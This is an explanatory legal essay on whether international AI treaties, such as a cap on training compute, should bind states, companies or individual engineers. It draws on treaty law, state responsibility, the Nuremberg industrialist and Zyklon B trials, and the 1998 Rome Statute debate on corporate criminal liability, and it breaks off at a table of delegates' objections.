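# Whether international AI agreements should bind states, firms or individual engineers

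## Who an international rule can bind

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments governments make to one another about how people may build and use AI systems. Private companies build most of those systems, so the drafters of an agreement have to decide whether to place the duty on the state, the company, or the people who do the work.

Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above a compute threshold. A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data, and a compute threshold limits the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in that computation. If a company based in a member state exceeds the limit, it has not broken the treaty under the ordinary rules of international law, because it never joined the treaty. Its home state may have broken it, depending on what that state promised and what it did to stop the run. The engineers who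 launched the run have probably broken no international rule, though they may have broken a national statute.

Drafters can change each of those answers. The party on whom a treaty places a duty is its addressee, and the addressee may differ from the party whose conduct the drafters want to change. Climate treaties address states, for example, while companies and households emit much of the gas. Lawyers also separate the natural person, meaning a human being, from the legal person, an entity such as a company that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own. (Some UN texts use "juridical person" for the latter.)

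Whom a rule binds matters more for AI than for most weapons because companies build the most advanced models. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, are few. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) chose three leading frontier models to test on human rights law in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, and all three came from American companies: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3. The main rivals abroad are Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Staff move easily between employers, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The legal researcher Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that a multilateral cap on compute would have to regulate companies and individual researchers as well as public bodies, which makes arms control an imperfect model for it.

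### Treaties and consent

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the rules on treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A state can consent to be bound by signing, ratifying or acceding to a treaty, or by another agreed means. If the treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind the state to perform it, but the state must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

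Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars them from using their own national law as an excuse for failing to do so. A government that accepts a limit on training runs cannot justify a breach by saying that its parliament declined to pass the necessary law. Under Articles 34 and 35, a state outside the treaty has no obligation under it unless it expressly accepts that obligation in writing. Because of this rule of state consent, a ban agreed by fifty states leaves any other state free to host the banned activity.

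A party can also end its consent by withdrawing on the terms the treaty sets. If the treaty has no withdrawal terms, a party can withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

Customary international law, which grows out of the general practice that states accept as law, can bind states that are not party to a treaty. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, gives the example of the United States, which remains bound by customary duties on climate change even after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect. However, custom requires established state practice, and a new treaty's numerical limit on training runs would have none at first.

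### When a state answers for a company

A company's misconduct can put its home state in breach of its obligations by two routes. The framework for both comes from the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop and make reparation, and an injured state may take countermeasures to press it to do so. The articles cover only the responsibility of states, not that of companies.

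Attribution means attaching an act or omission to a state. The law does not attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do, though in theory it could. According to the Commission's commentary (United Nations edition), this is because states answer for what they do as organisations, while private persons act on their own account. The conduct of an organ of government, such as a ministry or an army, always counts as the state's own. If a defence ministry carried out the prohibited run on its own machines, its state would therefore be in breach immediately, even if the responsible unit had a separate legal personality. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that attribution does not depend on whether a human or a machine performed the act, so using software would not avoid the breach either.

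Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the private party acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The leading case, as the International Law Commission recounts it, set a high bar. It concerned the contras, an armed group that the United States financed in Nicaragua in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, found that heavy subsidies and even general control over a dependent force did not make the group's abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations. By that measure, a company's training run would become an act of the state if the state ordered it, but not merely because the company received public grants or a large government contract.

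The other route is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by private parties under its jurisdiction. This route doesn't require proof that the company acted for the government. The seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 illustrates both routes. The International Law Commission explains that a host state is not responsible for the acts of private individuals who seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. Iran's authorities failed to take those steps and then endorsed the seizure. Their endorsement made the militants' conduct Iran's own.

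In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice applied due diligence to an industrial problem. Some participants had argued that private emissions are not attributable to states. The judges replied that the question "does not arise", because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, for instance by not taking the legislative measures needed to limit private emissions. Foster calls this duty to regulate private conduct the "golden thread" of the opinion. Advisory opinions are not binding, but states and courts treat them as authoritative statements of binding law.

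Due diligence has limits that matter for AI. States must use "all means reasonably available to them", as a University of Auckland paper quotes the opinion, but they don't have to succeed. A government with a sound licensing law and competent inspectors might comply fully and still miss a secret training run. The standard does rise with the probability and gravity of the harm, so a state that believed a run could be catastrophic would have to do much more than routine paperwork. Reparation is harder to obtain than a finding of breach. The International Court of Justice observed that a state can be responsible even if no damage has occurred, but reparation requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The opinion concerns the climate, and applying it to AI is an argument by analogy, so drafters who want a duty to supervise AI companies would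 do better to write it into the treaty.

### Four places to put the duty

The simplest design puts a duty on the state alone. The state promises a result and chooses how to restrain its companies. A private training run above the threshold breaches the treaty if the parties have promised that no such run will take place on their territory, but not if they have promised only that their own agencies will stay within the threshold.

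A treaty can instead require each state to regulate or punish firms and people, as anti-corruption treaties do. A firm is then bound indirectly, through the law that the treaty obliges the state to enact. One practical advantage is that a breach is easy to prove. According to the United Nations commentary, a state that has promised to enact a law breaks its promise by not enacting it, and no other state has to show any particular damage.

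A direct obligation on firms binds them under international law itself, without relying on national law. In *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, the American legal scholar Vázquez (2005) finds no conceptual obstacle to such obligations, since states are free to agree on them, but he finds very few examples. The norms that do apply directly to private parties mostly concern war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour. He argues that states will resist direct obligations that come with an effective enforcement mechanism, because they would lose control over compliance. But without such a mechanism, companies will probably disregard the obligations, which would discredit international law generally.

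Some history supports the prediction. In 2003 a UN human rights sub-commission approved a set of norms addressed to companies, and in 2004 its parent body shelved them. But Vázquez attributes this largely to business lobbying, so the episode is better evidence of what companies can prevent than of what states want. López Latorre (2020), in *In Defence of Direct Obligations for Businesses Under International Human Rights Law*, disagrees with Vázquez about the present law and argues that businesses already have direct obligations, but he also holds that these depend wholly on states to implement and enforce them. For someone drafting an AI treaty, the two positions have similar implications, because under either one a company has little to fear until a state acts.

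The European Union is a partial exception, because its AI Act places duties directly on developers. A company can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, over prohibited systems. But Pearce concedes that EU enforcement is often not subject to the usual limits of treaties. The member states have given common institutions the power to legislate, which few states elsewhere have done.

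Finally, international law can make individuals criminally responsible. The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide and comparable crimes. It can try only people because the states that founded it in 1998 left companies out. Pearce recommends studying the court as the leading multilateral mechanism for enforcing duties on anyone other than states, but doubts that governments would ever put dangerous AI development under such a court.

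### Duty, forum and penalty

Who owes a duty under a treaty, which court or body enforces it, and who bears the penalty are separate questions, and the four designs differ on them. People often say that a treaty "binds companies" when they mean only that companies bear the penalty.

| Design | Who owes the duty | Who enforces it | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the state alone | The state | Other states, or an international court whose jurisdiction the state has accepted | The state |
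| Duty on the state to regulate or punish | The state under the treaty; the firm or person under national law | Other states against the state; national regulators and courts against the firm or person | The state for failing to legislate or enforce; the firm or person for the forbidden act |
| Direct obligation on firms | The company | An international body, or national courts applying the international rule | The company |
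| Criminal responsibility of individuals | The natural person | An international criminal court, or national courts | The convicted person |

The columns may not match in practice. National courts may be the only ones to try a person for an international crime. A state may pay compensation for harm a company caused and never recover the money from that company. A direct duty on companies could also exist in law without any enforcement, as Vázquez warns.

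### Criminal, civil and administrative liability

Liability for breaking a rule can be criminal, civil or administrative. In a criminal case, a court convicts and punishes the offender, usually after applying a demanding standard of proof, and the conviction carries public condemnation. In a civil case, an injured party sues for compensation or asks a judge to order the conduct to stop. In an administrative case, a regulator can impose a fine or withdraw a licence. For an AI company in the middle of a training run, a suspended licence might matter more than a prosecution that reaches trial three years later.

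Some legal systems do not convict companies of crimes. Traditional criminal law punishes a blameworthy human choice, and a company has no mind of its own with which to make one. It also cannot go to prison, and a fine falls on shareholders and employees who may have known nothing about the offence. Germany therefore fines companies for regulatory offences instead of convicting them of crimes. Systems that do convict companies treat the intentions of senior managers as the company's own, or punish the company for organising itself badly.

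Bribery law shows how widely countries differ on whether companies can be criminally liable. Among the parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, a treaty against bribing foreign officials, 27 (66%) had criminal liability for companies and 11 (27%) had non-criminal forms, according to NYU's *Legal Person Liability is a Key Component of the Emerging Rules*. At least two countries, Mexico and the United States, had both. The OECD's *The Liability of Legal Persons for Foreign Bribery* reports that many of these countries introduced company liability for corruption only after the convention took effect in 1999. Anti-corruption treaties oblige states to make companies liable but allow the sanctions to be criminal, civil or administrative, as the Council of Europe's *Liability of the Legal Person (Entity)* explains. If an AI treaty required criminal convictions for companies, some governments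 would have to change a basic principle of their law before they could join.

### Three tests for comparing the designs

Enforcement capacity is the ability of a court or other authority to detect a breach and penalise it. This requires access to data centres and company records, and power over assets or people. Governments have most of this power within their own borders, and international bodies have very little unless governments give it to them.

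The test of state consent is which states would accept a given design. Which states sign matters more than how many, because a treaty on frontier training without the United States or China would miss most of the companies that do it. Consent and enforcement capacity are hard to secure together if Vázquez is right that states resist international duties on companies most when the enforcement would work.

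Ease of evasion is how easily the party bound by a rule can escape enforcement. Pearce describes a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company develops AI unlawfully in one country and profits from it in another, and no national regulator can review everything the company does abroad. A firm can also move its computing to a state outside the treaty or put the work in a new subsidiary. An engineer cannot set up a subsidiary but can take a job in another country.

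## Nuremberg, 1945 to 1948: officials, organisations and company managers on trial

After the Second World War, international courts and military tribunals began to punish individuals on a large scale for breaches of international law. In August 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed on a charter for an International Military Tribunal, which tried the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany at Nuremberg. Defence lawyers argued that international law concerns the acts of sovereign states and provides no punishment for individuals. They also argued that state sovereignty protects anyone who carries out an act of state.

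The judges rejected both arguments in 1946. They wrote that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that the law can be enforced only by punishing those men. The abstract entity in the defence argument was the state, and the judges were refusing to let officials use it to avoid responsibility. They did not decide whether a court could convict a company, so the sentence is not a reason to leave companies out of international criminal law.

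The chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, had given the practical reason in his opening speech (reproduced by PHDN, 1945). Subordinates had traditionally pleaded their superiors' orders, and the superiors had pleaded that those orders were acts of state, so practically nobody answered for the greatest crimes. The Charter ruled out both defences, though the tribunal could reduce the sentence of someone who had followed orders. Similar excuses are available in a company, where an engineer can point to the director's instructions and the director can say the engineer did the work.

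### Declaring an organisation criminal

Under Article 9 of the Charter, the tribunal could also declare an organisation criminal during the trial of one of its members, in connection with an act for which it might convict that member. The tribunal had to give notice that prosecutors wanted a declaration, and other members could apply to be heard. Under Article 10, each country that had signed the agreement could then try other people for membership, and its courts had to treat the organisation's criminal nature as proved. Law No. 10 of the Control Council, the body through which the four powers governed occupied Germany, allowed penalties up to death for membership.

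In the judgment, as reproduced by the human rights centre EHRAC (2023), the judges called declaring an organisation criminal "a far-reaching and novel procedure" that could cause great injustice without safeguards. They insisted that guilt is personal, so they narrowed the declarations. A criminal group had to have a common purpose and a connection with crimes under the Charter. The declarations excluded members who had not known of the criminal purposes or acts and people whom the state had drafted, unless they had personally taken part in the crimes. The judges were cautious because a declaration could affect so many people: prosecutors sought one against the Nazi Party Leadership Corps, which had at least 600,000 members.

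The prosecution asked the tribunal to declare seven bodies criminal. The tribunal did so for the Nazi Party's Leadership Corps, the SS (the party's paramilitary force), the Gestapo (the secret police) and the SD (the SS intelligence service), but not for the SA (an older party militia), the Reich Cabinet, or the General Staff and High Command. The cabinet and the military leadership were small enough for courts to try their members individually. The Soviet judge dissented on both.

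None of the seven organisations was a company, and none was sentenced. The declaration of criminality imposed no fine and took no property, because its legal effect was on members in later trials. The Allies dissolved the Nazi organisations separately, by decree.

One of those later trials shows how much prosecutors still had to prove. In the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the judges acquitted all three managers of the chemical company IG Farben who were charged with SS membership. Heinrich Buetefisch held an honorary SS rank but had refused to get a uniform or attend functions. Another manager had belonged to an SS riding unit, which the international tribunal had excluded from its declaration. If an AI treaty copied this procedure and a court declared a laboratory criminal, the staff would face trial, but the laboratory's computers and model weights would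 remain in place.

### The trials of industrialists

Lindner writes in *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial* that the Allies planned a second international trial that would have included the arms manufacturer Alfried Krupp and several IG Farben managers. It never took place, and American tribunals at Nuremberg instead held twelve further trials, three of them against industrialists.

| Case | Main business | People tried | People convicted | Heaviest sentence |
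|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flick, 1947 | Coal and steel | 6 | 3 | 7 years |
| IG Farben, 1947–1948 | Chemicals | 23 | 13 | 8 years |
| Krupp, 1947–1948 | Steel and arms | 12 | 11 | 12 years and forfeiture of property |

Alfried Krupp owned the firm personally, so the forfeiture in his sentence applied to the whole business until the American High Commissioner cancelled the forfeiture in 1951.

Prosecutors indicted 24 people in the IG Farben case, but one was too ill to stand trial. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case 6, The IG Farben Case* lists nine convictions for plunder and five for forced labour. The judges convicted thirteen people in total, because Fritz ter Meer, the company's technical head, was guilty of both. They acquitted all the defendants of planning or waging aggressive war.

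No company was a defendant. The IG Farben indictment alleged that the managers had acted "through the instrumentality of Farben", and the judges adopted this language. They even found that offences against property "were committed by Farben" in occupied countries, and that the company's conduct violated the Hague Regulations, which protect property under military occupation. But the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII* records their explanation that the company was not on trial and could not receive a criminal penalty, and that they had used its name to describe the "instrumentality of cohesion" behind the acts.

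The historian Guillaume Mouralis said yes when Justice Info, a news site on international justice, asked whether Nuremberg was a starting point for the criminal liability of companies and their executives. The judgments support this much better for executives than for companies. The judges found that companies had acted unlawfully but reached no verdict on them.

To convict a manager, the prosecution had to prove that he took part in the illegal act, or that he knew of it and authorised or approved it. In either case, he had to know the facts that made the act criminal. A seat on the managing board was not enough to convict him, but he could not use the corporate structure to avoid liability for acts that he ordered or assisted. The judges admitted that this standard left gaps, because some records had been destroyed and the court could not always tell where or when the company had set a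 policy. Prosecutors of an AI company would have the same difficulty if a decision to exceed a compute threshold emerged from several meetings and nobody recorded it.

Managers accused of using forced labour pleaded necessity. The German state set production quotas, allocated the workers, and threatened anyone who resisted with a concentration camp or death. The judges accepted the plea from managers who had merely complied, but not from those who had shown initiative. In the Flick case, for example, the judges rejected the plea from Friedrich Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss because they had sought to build more freight cars than the government's quota required, and Weiss had obtained Russian prisoners of war to do it.

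Paul Hebert, one of the IG Farben judges, thought his colleagues too lenient. He believed the managers had wanted the labour, so compulsion did not explain their conduct, and he would have convicted all but three of the defendants on that count. The same disagreement could arise if a government ordered an AI company to exceed a treaty limit that its managers already wanted to exceed.

Technical and junior staff had no general exemption. Walter Duerrfeld, the chief engineer of IG Farben's construction site at Auschwitz, received eight years, the joint longest sentence in the case. He supervised the work, dealt with the SS over the supply of prisoners, and saw the prisoners working when he inspected the site. Hans Kugler, who ranked below the managing board, received eighteen months for his part in forcing French dye makers to surrender a 51% interest in their industry. The judges accepted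 that two board members had directed him, but convicted him because he knew that the French had not freely agreed.

### The seizure of IG Farben

IG Farben received its heaviest penalty before any of its managers were tried. On 30 November 1945, the Control Council's *Law No. 9* (1945) seized all the company's plants and other assets in Germany and transferred legal title to the Council. The Ashburton Guardian's *Two New Laws* (1945), a news report from Berlin, put the number of plants at 300. In the law's preamble, the four powers stated that the company had "knowingly and prominently" built up Germany's war potential. This statement resembles a finding of guilt, but no court had made one. The managers' trial opened 21 months later and ended with acquittals on the charges of aggressive war.

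Under the decree, the Allies intended to use some plants for reparations, destroy those that served only for war, disperse the ownership of the rest, end the company's cartels, and control its research. In the western zones, the break-up eventually produced BASF, Bayer and Hoechst as the main successor companies. It removed the corporate structure but not the people or their expertise. Ter Meer, for instance, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956.

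The decree let the Allies sanction the whole firm at once without proving any individual's knowledge, which the criminal trials could not do. But about half a million shareholders lost control of their property without a trial. The method also depended on military victory, which had allowed the four powers to assume supreme authority in Germany. For an AI company in California or Hangzhou, the US or Chinese government would have to carry out such a seizure under its own law.

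### The Zyklon B case

A British military court in Hamburg considered how far responsibility extends inside a small firm. From 1 to 8 March 1946 it tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a pest-control company that arranged supplies of Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing vermin. The SS used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz and other camps. Bruno Tesch owned the firm. Karl Weinbacher, his deputy, had full authority to act when Tesch was travelling, which could be 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn was the senior gassing technician.

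The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) records the charge that the defendants had supplied gas that killed Allied nationals in concentration camps, knowing of that use. Prosecutors said that deliveries to Auschwitz had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that he had seen a travel report by Tesch in the firm's files in 1942. He said that in it Tesch described talking with military leaders about killing Jews with prussic acid, the active ingredient in Zyklon B, and undertook to train SS men in the method. Sehm had copied the details but burned his note the next day on a friend's advice. One stenographer remembered a travel report that mentioned using the gas on people, and another said that Tesch had told her of such killings.

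All three defendants denied knowing that the gas was used to kill people. Tesch's lawyer also argued that selling a product with legitimate uses could not be a war crime, and that the quantities sold were consistent with disinfecting large camps. Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that his client was an employee, like Sehm and the stenographer, neither of whom had been charged.

The judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, told the officers hearing the case that they had to be sure that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that this firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. He thought the prosecution's strongest point against Tesch was the inference that such a careful businessman must have known every detail of his business. He found no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew what the gas was for. On that point, the prosecution relied on the general conditions of the firm,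 including Weinbacher's access to its books and reports while he was in charge.

In Drosihn's case, the judge advocate asked instead whether the defendant could have influenced or prevented the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, he was not guilty, even if he knew how the gas was used. Drosihn travelled for much of the year to inspect equipment, and witnesses agreed that he had nothing to do with the business side. The court acquitted him. It sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death, and both were hanged.

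The officers gave only a verdict, so the summing-up is the best evidence of their reasoning, though it is not conclusive. They may have doubted that Drosihn knew of the gassings. He said that he had visited three camps and had once told Tesch of seeing things there that were contrary to human dignity, but he denied knowing of the gassings or of the amounts sent to Auschwitz. According to an exhibition text by Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), he was acquitted because it was not proven that he influenced sales, and he later returned to the firm as a partner.

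The IG Farben judges were more cautious about inferring knowledge. Three of the defendants sat on the board of Degesch, a company that supplied Zyklon B to the camps and in which IG Farben held 42.5%. The judges accepted that the SS had used the gas for mass murder, but held that large shipments proved little about what the three men knew, because crowded camps needed insecticide. They also found that the board seldom met and had no persuasive influence on management, and they acquitted all three on this charge.

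Drosihn's acquittal protects engineers less than it first appears to. He was charged over the supply of gas, which was not his job. A technician who maintains a data centre's cooling system might be in a similar position if managers elsewhere decide what to train. But an engineer who knowingly launches a prohibited training run performs the forbidden act, and one with authority to stop it also meets the judge advocate's test of influence.

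### The Nuremberg Principles

The UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg Charter and judgment on 11 December 1946, as the Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of international criminal law* recounts. The Assembly then asked the International Law Commission to formulate them, and the Commission produced seven principles in 1950. Under these principles, anyone who commits a crime under international law is responsible for it, even if national law sets no penalty. High office does not remove that responsibility, and neither does a superior's order if "a moral choice was in fact possible". The accused has a right to a fair trial, and complicity is itself a crime.

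In its commentary, the Commission identified the general rule that international law can impose obligations directly on individuals. The principles apply this rule only to crimes against peace, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Exceeding a compute threshold is not in itself any of these, so an AI treaty would have to create a new offence. The Commission left out the procedure for declaring organisations criminal, and no principle mentions companies, so delegates in Rome in 1998 could still argue about what Nuremberg had settled.

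## Rome, 1998: how companies were left out of the International Criminal Court

Delegates from 160 states met in Rome from 15 June to 17 July 1998 to write the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. The draft they started from included a provision that would have let the court try companies as well as people. They debated the provision in committee on the conference's second day and rewrote it in a working group over the next two and a half weeks, but the final treaty does not contain it. Courts and governments have since cited that outcome as evidence of how states regard companies and international crime.

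### The draft before the conference

In the 1950s a UN committee rejected an Australian proposal to include legal persons, such as companies, in an earlier plan for such a court. The question came up again in 1996, when governments were preparing the text that became the Rome Statute. According to the United Nations' *Summary of the Proceedings of the Preparatory Committee* (1996), some delegations preferred to concentrate on individuals, because individuals control companies. Several said that criminal liability for companies conflicted with their national law. The summary also records the arguments that a company's liability could be important for restitution and that the Nuremberg judgment had applied the principle. The Nuremberg argument was misleading, because the tribunal never tried a company.

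By April 1998, the draft statute had two paragraphs on companies and other legal persons in Article 23, which dealt with individual criminal responsibility. The United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Committee* (1998) prints both in square brackets, which mark text that states had not agreed on. Paragraph 5 would have given the court jurisdiction over legal persons other than states for crimes committed on their behalf or by their agencies or representatives. Paragraph 6 added that a legal person's responsibility did not exclude that of the people involved.

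This rule did not require any individual to be convicted, and it covered charities and political parties as well as businesses, provided they had legal personality. A separate draft article listed possible penalties: fines, dissolution, a ban on activities, closure of the premises used in the crime, forfeiture and reparation.

A footnote to the two paragraphs recorded "a deep divergence of views". Many delegations were strongly opposed, some were strongly in favour, and others had an open mind. Some thought that providing for only civil or administrative responsibility could be a middle ground, though the footnote adds that delegates had not discussed this thoroughly. This option might have suited countries such as Germany, which fine companies without convicting them, but nobody took it up in the main debate.

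### France's proposal of 16 June

The debate took place on 16 June in the Committee of the Whole, the conference's main negotiating body. Per Saland of Sweden, who coordinated the talks on general principles of criminal law, introduced the draft. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1998), he called including legal persons "a major political issue" and said the working group needed guidance on it before its lawyers could finish the article.

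France then proposed a replacement for both paragraphs. Its delegate, Le Fraper du Hellen, acknowledged that many countries had no such concept in their own law or doubted that an international court could apply it. But she argued that the statute should go at least as far as the Nuremberg Charter had gone with criminal organisations. She described five principles:

1. An organisation could be responsible only if a natural person had already committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction. Individuals would remain responsible too, so nobody could hide behind the organisation.
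2. The new paragraph 5 would follow a provision of the Nuremberg Charter, evidently the power to declare an organisation criminal.
3. The court's decision that an organisation was criminal would bind the states that had joined the treaty, and they could not question it. She accepted that this needed more discussion.
4. Those states would have to take the steps needed to give effect to the decision.
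5. An organisation that the court had declared criminal could be punished, but only by a fine or by confiscation of the proceeds of crime.

France said it wanted to build a bridge between countries that accepted the criminal responsibility of organisations and countries that did not. The proposed penalties were milder than those in French law. *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*, a collection of legal texts, includes provisions of the French Penal Code under which a legal person that commits crimes against humanity can lose any or all of its assets.

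The appeal to Nuremberg was the weakest part of the French case. China's delegate, Hu Bin, correctly replied that the Nuremberg declarations were used to try members, not to punish the organisations. He also pointed out that victors had conducted those trials, whereas the new court would work in a much more complex political situation. Cuba added that in 1945 everyone already knew which organisations were meant, but a permanent court would need a lasting definition.

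### What the delegates said

Twenty-nine delegates spoke on the question after France. About a dozen wanted to leave legal persons out of the statute. Jordan, Japan, Tunisia, Kenya and South Korea welcomed the French proposal or supported it with conditions. Most of the others were interested but had one or more doubts.

#### National law and complementarity

The most technical objection concerned complementarity, the rule that the International Criminal Court acts only where national courts are unwilling or unable to. Ukraine's delegate liked the French proposal but asked whether the court would treat a country's procedures as "ineffective or non-existent" if that country's law did not recognise the criminal responsibility of organisations. In that case, the court could take over any case against a company from that country, however well the country's courts worked. Governments had accepted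 the court partly because complementarity let them keep cases they could handle themselves, and some would lose that protection in cases against companies.

Cuba raised the same problem on behalf of other countries, since its own law recognised that companies could commit crimes. Australia, Slovenia and El Salvador said theirs did too, yet none of the four supported the paragraphs before the committee, and Slovenia and El Salvador wanted them removed. Differences between national systems were therefore a real obstacle, but a country's own law did not reliably predict its position.

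Slovenia's delegate proposed leaving the criminal responsibility of legal persons to future legislators. Slovenia had recently introduced such responsibility in its own law, which had taken some forty provisions, and the delegate thought that one or two paragraphs in the statute would not be enough.

#### Enforcement

Australia doubted that the court could enforce a finding against an organisation. Argentina agreed that enforcement would be very difficult. It said France appeared to have solved the problem by making states carry out the court's decisions, but this would add to their obligations. Mexico thought that passing the problem to national legislatures would make things harder for states, particularly those with no law on the subject.

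These doubts were reasonable, but they also apply to people. The court has no police force and depends on states to arrest suspects. The final statute lets it fine convicted people and order them to forfeit the proceeds of their crimes, and states have to enforce those orders. Collecting a fine from a company with assets in several countries may be harder, but the process would be similar.

#### A company as defendant

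Sweden's delegate, Bergman, asked who would represent a company in court. The obvious person might be a director facing charges for the same act, whose interests could conflict with the company's. The director might want to say that the board had approved everything, for example, while the company's best defence might be that the director had acted alone. Bergman also asked what would happen if the company closed down to escape responsibility. She did not think delegates could solve such problems in a few weeks.

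Kenya had already suggested that the individual behind the act should appear for the company, but this leads to the conflict that Sweden described. National systems that prosecute companies have answers to both questions, but the conference would have had to choose among them. An AI treaty with penalties for firms would need rules on the same points, especially if a developer could transfer its model and staff to a new company before trial.

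#### The exemption for states

Lebanon argued that because the statute excluded state responsibility, it also had to exclude the responsibility of other legal persons. Syria saw a contradiction in prosecuting some legal persons while exempting states, which are legal persons too. Poland asked how the court would distinguish the party from the state in a country with a one-party government.

The argument from consistency has a weakness. International law already has separate rules on state responsibility, which the draft statute preserved, but no comparable rules for companies. Exempting both therefore leaves only companies without any international accountability. Poland's question about where to draw the line is harder to answer. It would come up again if a treaty exempted states but covered AI developers, because a government may own part of a laboratory, direct some of its work or place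 officials on its board.

#### Individual guilt and the purpose of the court

Greece saw no need to include companies because there was "no criminal responsibility which could not be traced back to individuals". Egypt made a similar point, and Syria thought the provision on aiding and abetting would be enough. Sweden, Denmark (also speaking for Finland), Venezuela and Poland objected that the court was meant to deal with individual responsibility. Mexico wanted the first article of the statute to limit jurisdiction explicitly to natural persons.

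The IG Farben trial is evidence against the Greek position, because gaps in the records sometimes kept the judges from tracing the company's policies to particular managers.

Tanzania's delegate, Manongi, gave the only concrete example of what companies had allegedly done. One allegation about the 1994 genocide in Rwanda was that companies had bought arms with their profits, stored them in their warehouses and let others distribute them from there, with the full knowledge of the companies' representatives. Manongi wanted the court to convict the representatives and also hold the company liable, "if only by paying fines or by being liquidated". Tanzania preferred the April draft to France's version. In Tanzania's example, punishing individuals might not be enough, because the company would still have its warehouses and profits after its representatives went to prison.

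#### Definitions, time and accession

Several delegations worried about vague terms. Thailand thought it would be difficult to decide which organisations were criminal. Mexico, supported by Portugal, said that the court would need exhaustive standards for deciding when someone had acted for a criminal organisation. Without them, the court would breach the principle that nobody can be punished for something the law had not already defined as a crime. Singapore disliked a blanket declaration against an organisation and would rather have kept the April text, which treated companies the same way as people.

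Iran warned that including companies might discourage states from joining, since many legal systems had no concept of criminal liability for companies. The American delegate, Harris, offered to work on definitions and a standard of proof but expected consensus to be difficult. He said that failing to reach it would not "seriously undermine the effectiveness of the Court". That made companies an easy subject to drop, because negotiators had less than five weeks to settle the entire statute.

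Partway through the debate, the chairman, Philippe Kirsch of Canada, concluded that most delegations considered the French proposal an improvement. At the end he said the discussion had confirmed the "substantive difficulties", and he sent the matter to the working group.

### The text of 3 July

The working group quickly abandoned the Nuremberg model, in which a court declared an organisation criminal. Under a paper of 19 June, the United Nations' *Document de travail sur l'article 23, paragraphes 5 et 6* (1998), the prosecutor would instead charge an organisation or legal person with a crime under the statute. The court could convict it after convicting an individual who held a position of control in it.

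By 3 July the group had revised the paper twice and narrowed it further. Biggs's *International Criminal Law and Corporate Actors* presents the July wording as France's original proposal, but that wording differs greatly from what France described on 16 June. Under the United Nations' *Working Paper on Article 23, Paragraphs 5 and 6* (1998), the court could convict a company only if the prosecutor met all of the following conditions.

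The prosecutor had to charge both a natural person and the company, and allege against both the facts about control and consent that the other conditions required. The prosecutor could file the charges together or separately, and the court could try the two defendants jointly.

The person had to have held a position of control in the company at the time of the crime. The court would decide this under the national law of the state where the company was registered, so the same job might count as control in one country but not in another. An ordinary employee's crime would not be enough, even if the company had profited from it.

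The person had to have committed the crime on the company's behalf, with its explicit consent and in the course of its activities. The June paper had required only the company's agreement. Requiring explicit consent made the test much stricter, because companies rarely pass a resolution approving a crime. A board that knew what a director was doing and said nothing might not have given explicit consent.

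The court had to convict the individual before it could convict the company. If that person died, escaped arrest or was acquitted, the company could not be convicted. The prosecutor also could not combine what several employees knew separately and attribute the combined knowledge to the company.

The June paper had covered any legal entity with private aims. The July text covered only corporations whose "concrete, real or dominant objective" was private profit or benefit. It excluded registered non-profit organisations, international public bodies, and states and other public bodies exercising state authority. A state-owned company trading for profit might still have been covered.

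An AI treaty that copied these conditions would leave large gaps. OpenAI would have been exempt when it was founded in 2015, because it was a non-profit. A developer could also exceed a compute threshold through a series of decisions by different teams, without any controlling manager committing the offence or the board giving explicit consent.

The working group's changes met some of the objections from 16 June but left others largely as they were.

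| Objection | Raised by | Effect of the 3 July text |
|---|---|---|
| "Criminal organisation" is too vague | Cuba, Argentina, Thailand | Dropped the term and covered only profit-seeking corporations |
| A declaration might bypass procedural safeguards | Singapore | Replaced the declaration with a charge and trial under the ordinary rules |
| Guilt can always be traced to individuals | Greece, Egypt | Required an individual's conviction first, but still allowed punishment of the company |
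| States are exempt, so companies should be too | Lebanon, Syria, Poland | Spelled out the exemption for public bodies, but kept companies liable |
| Some national courts cannot convict companies | Ukraine, Cuba, Sweden | No change |
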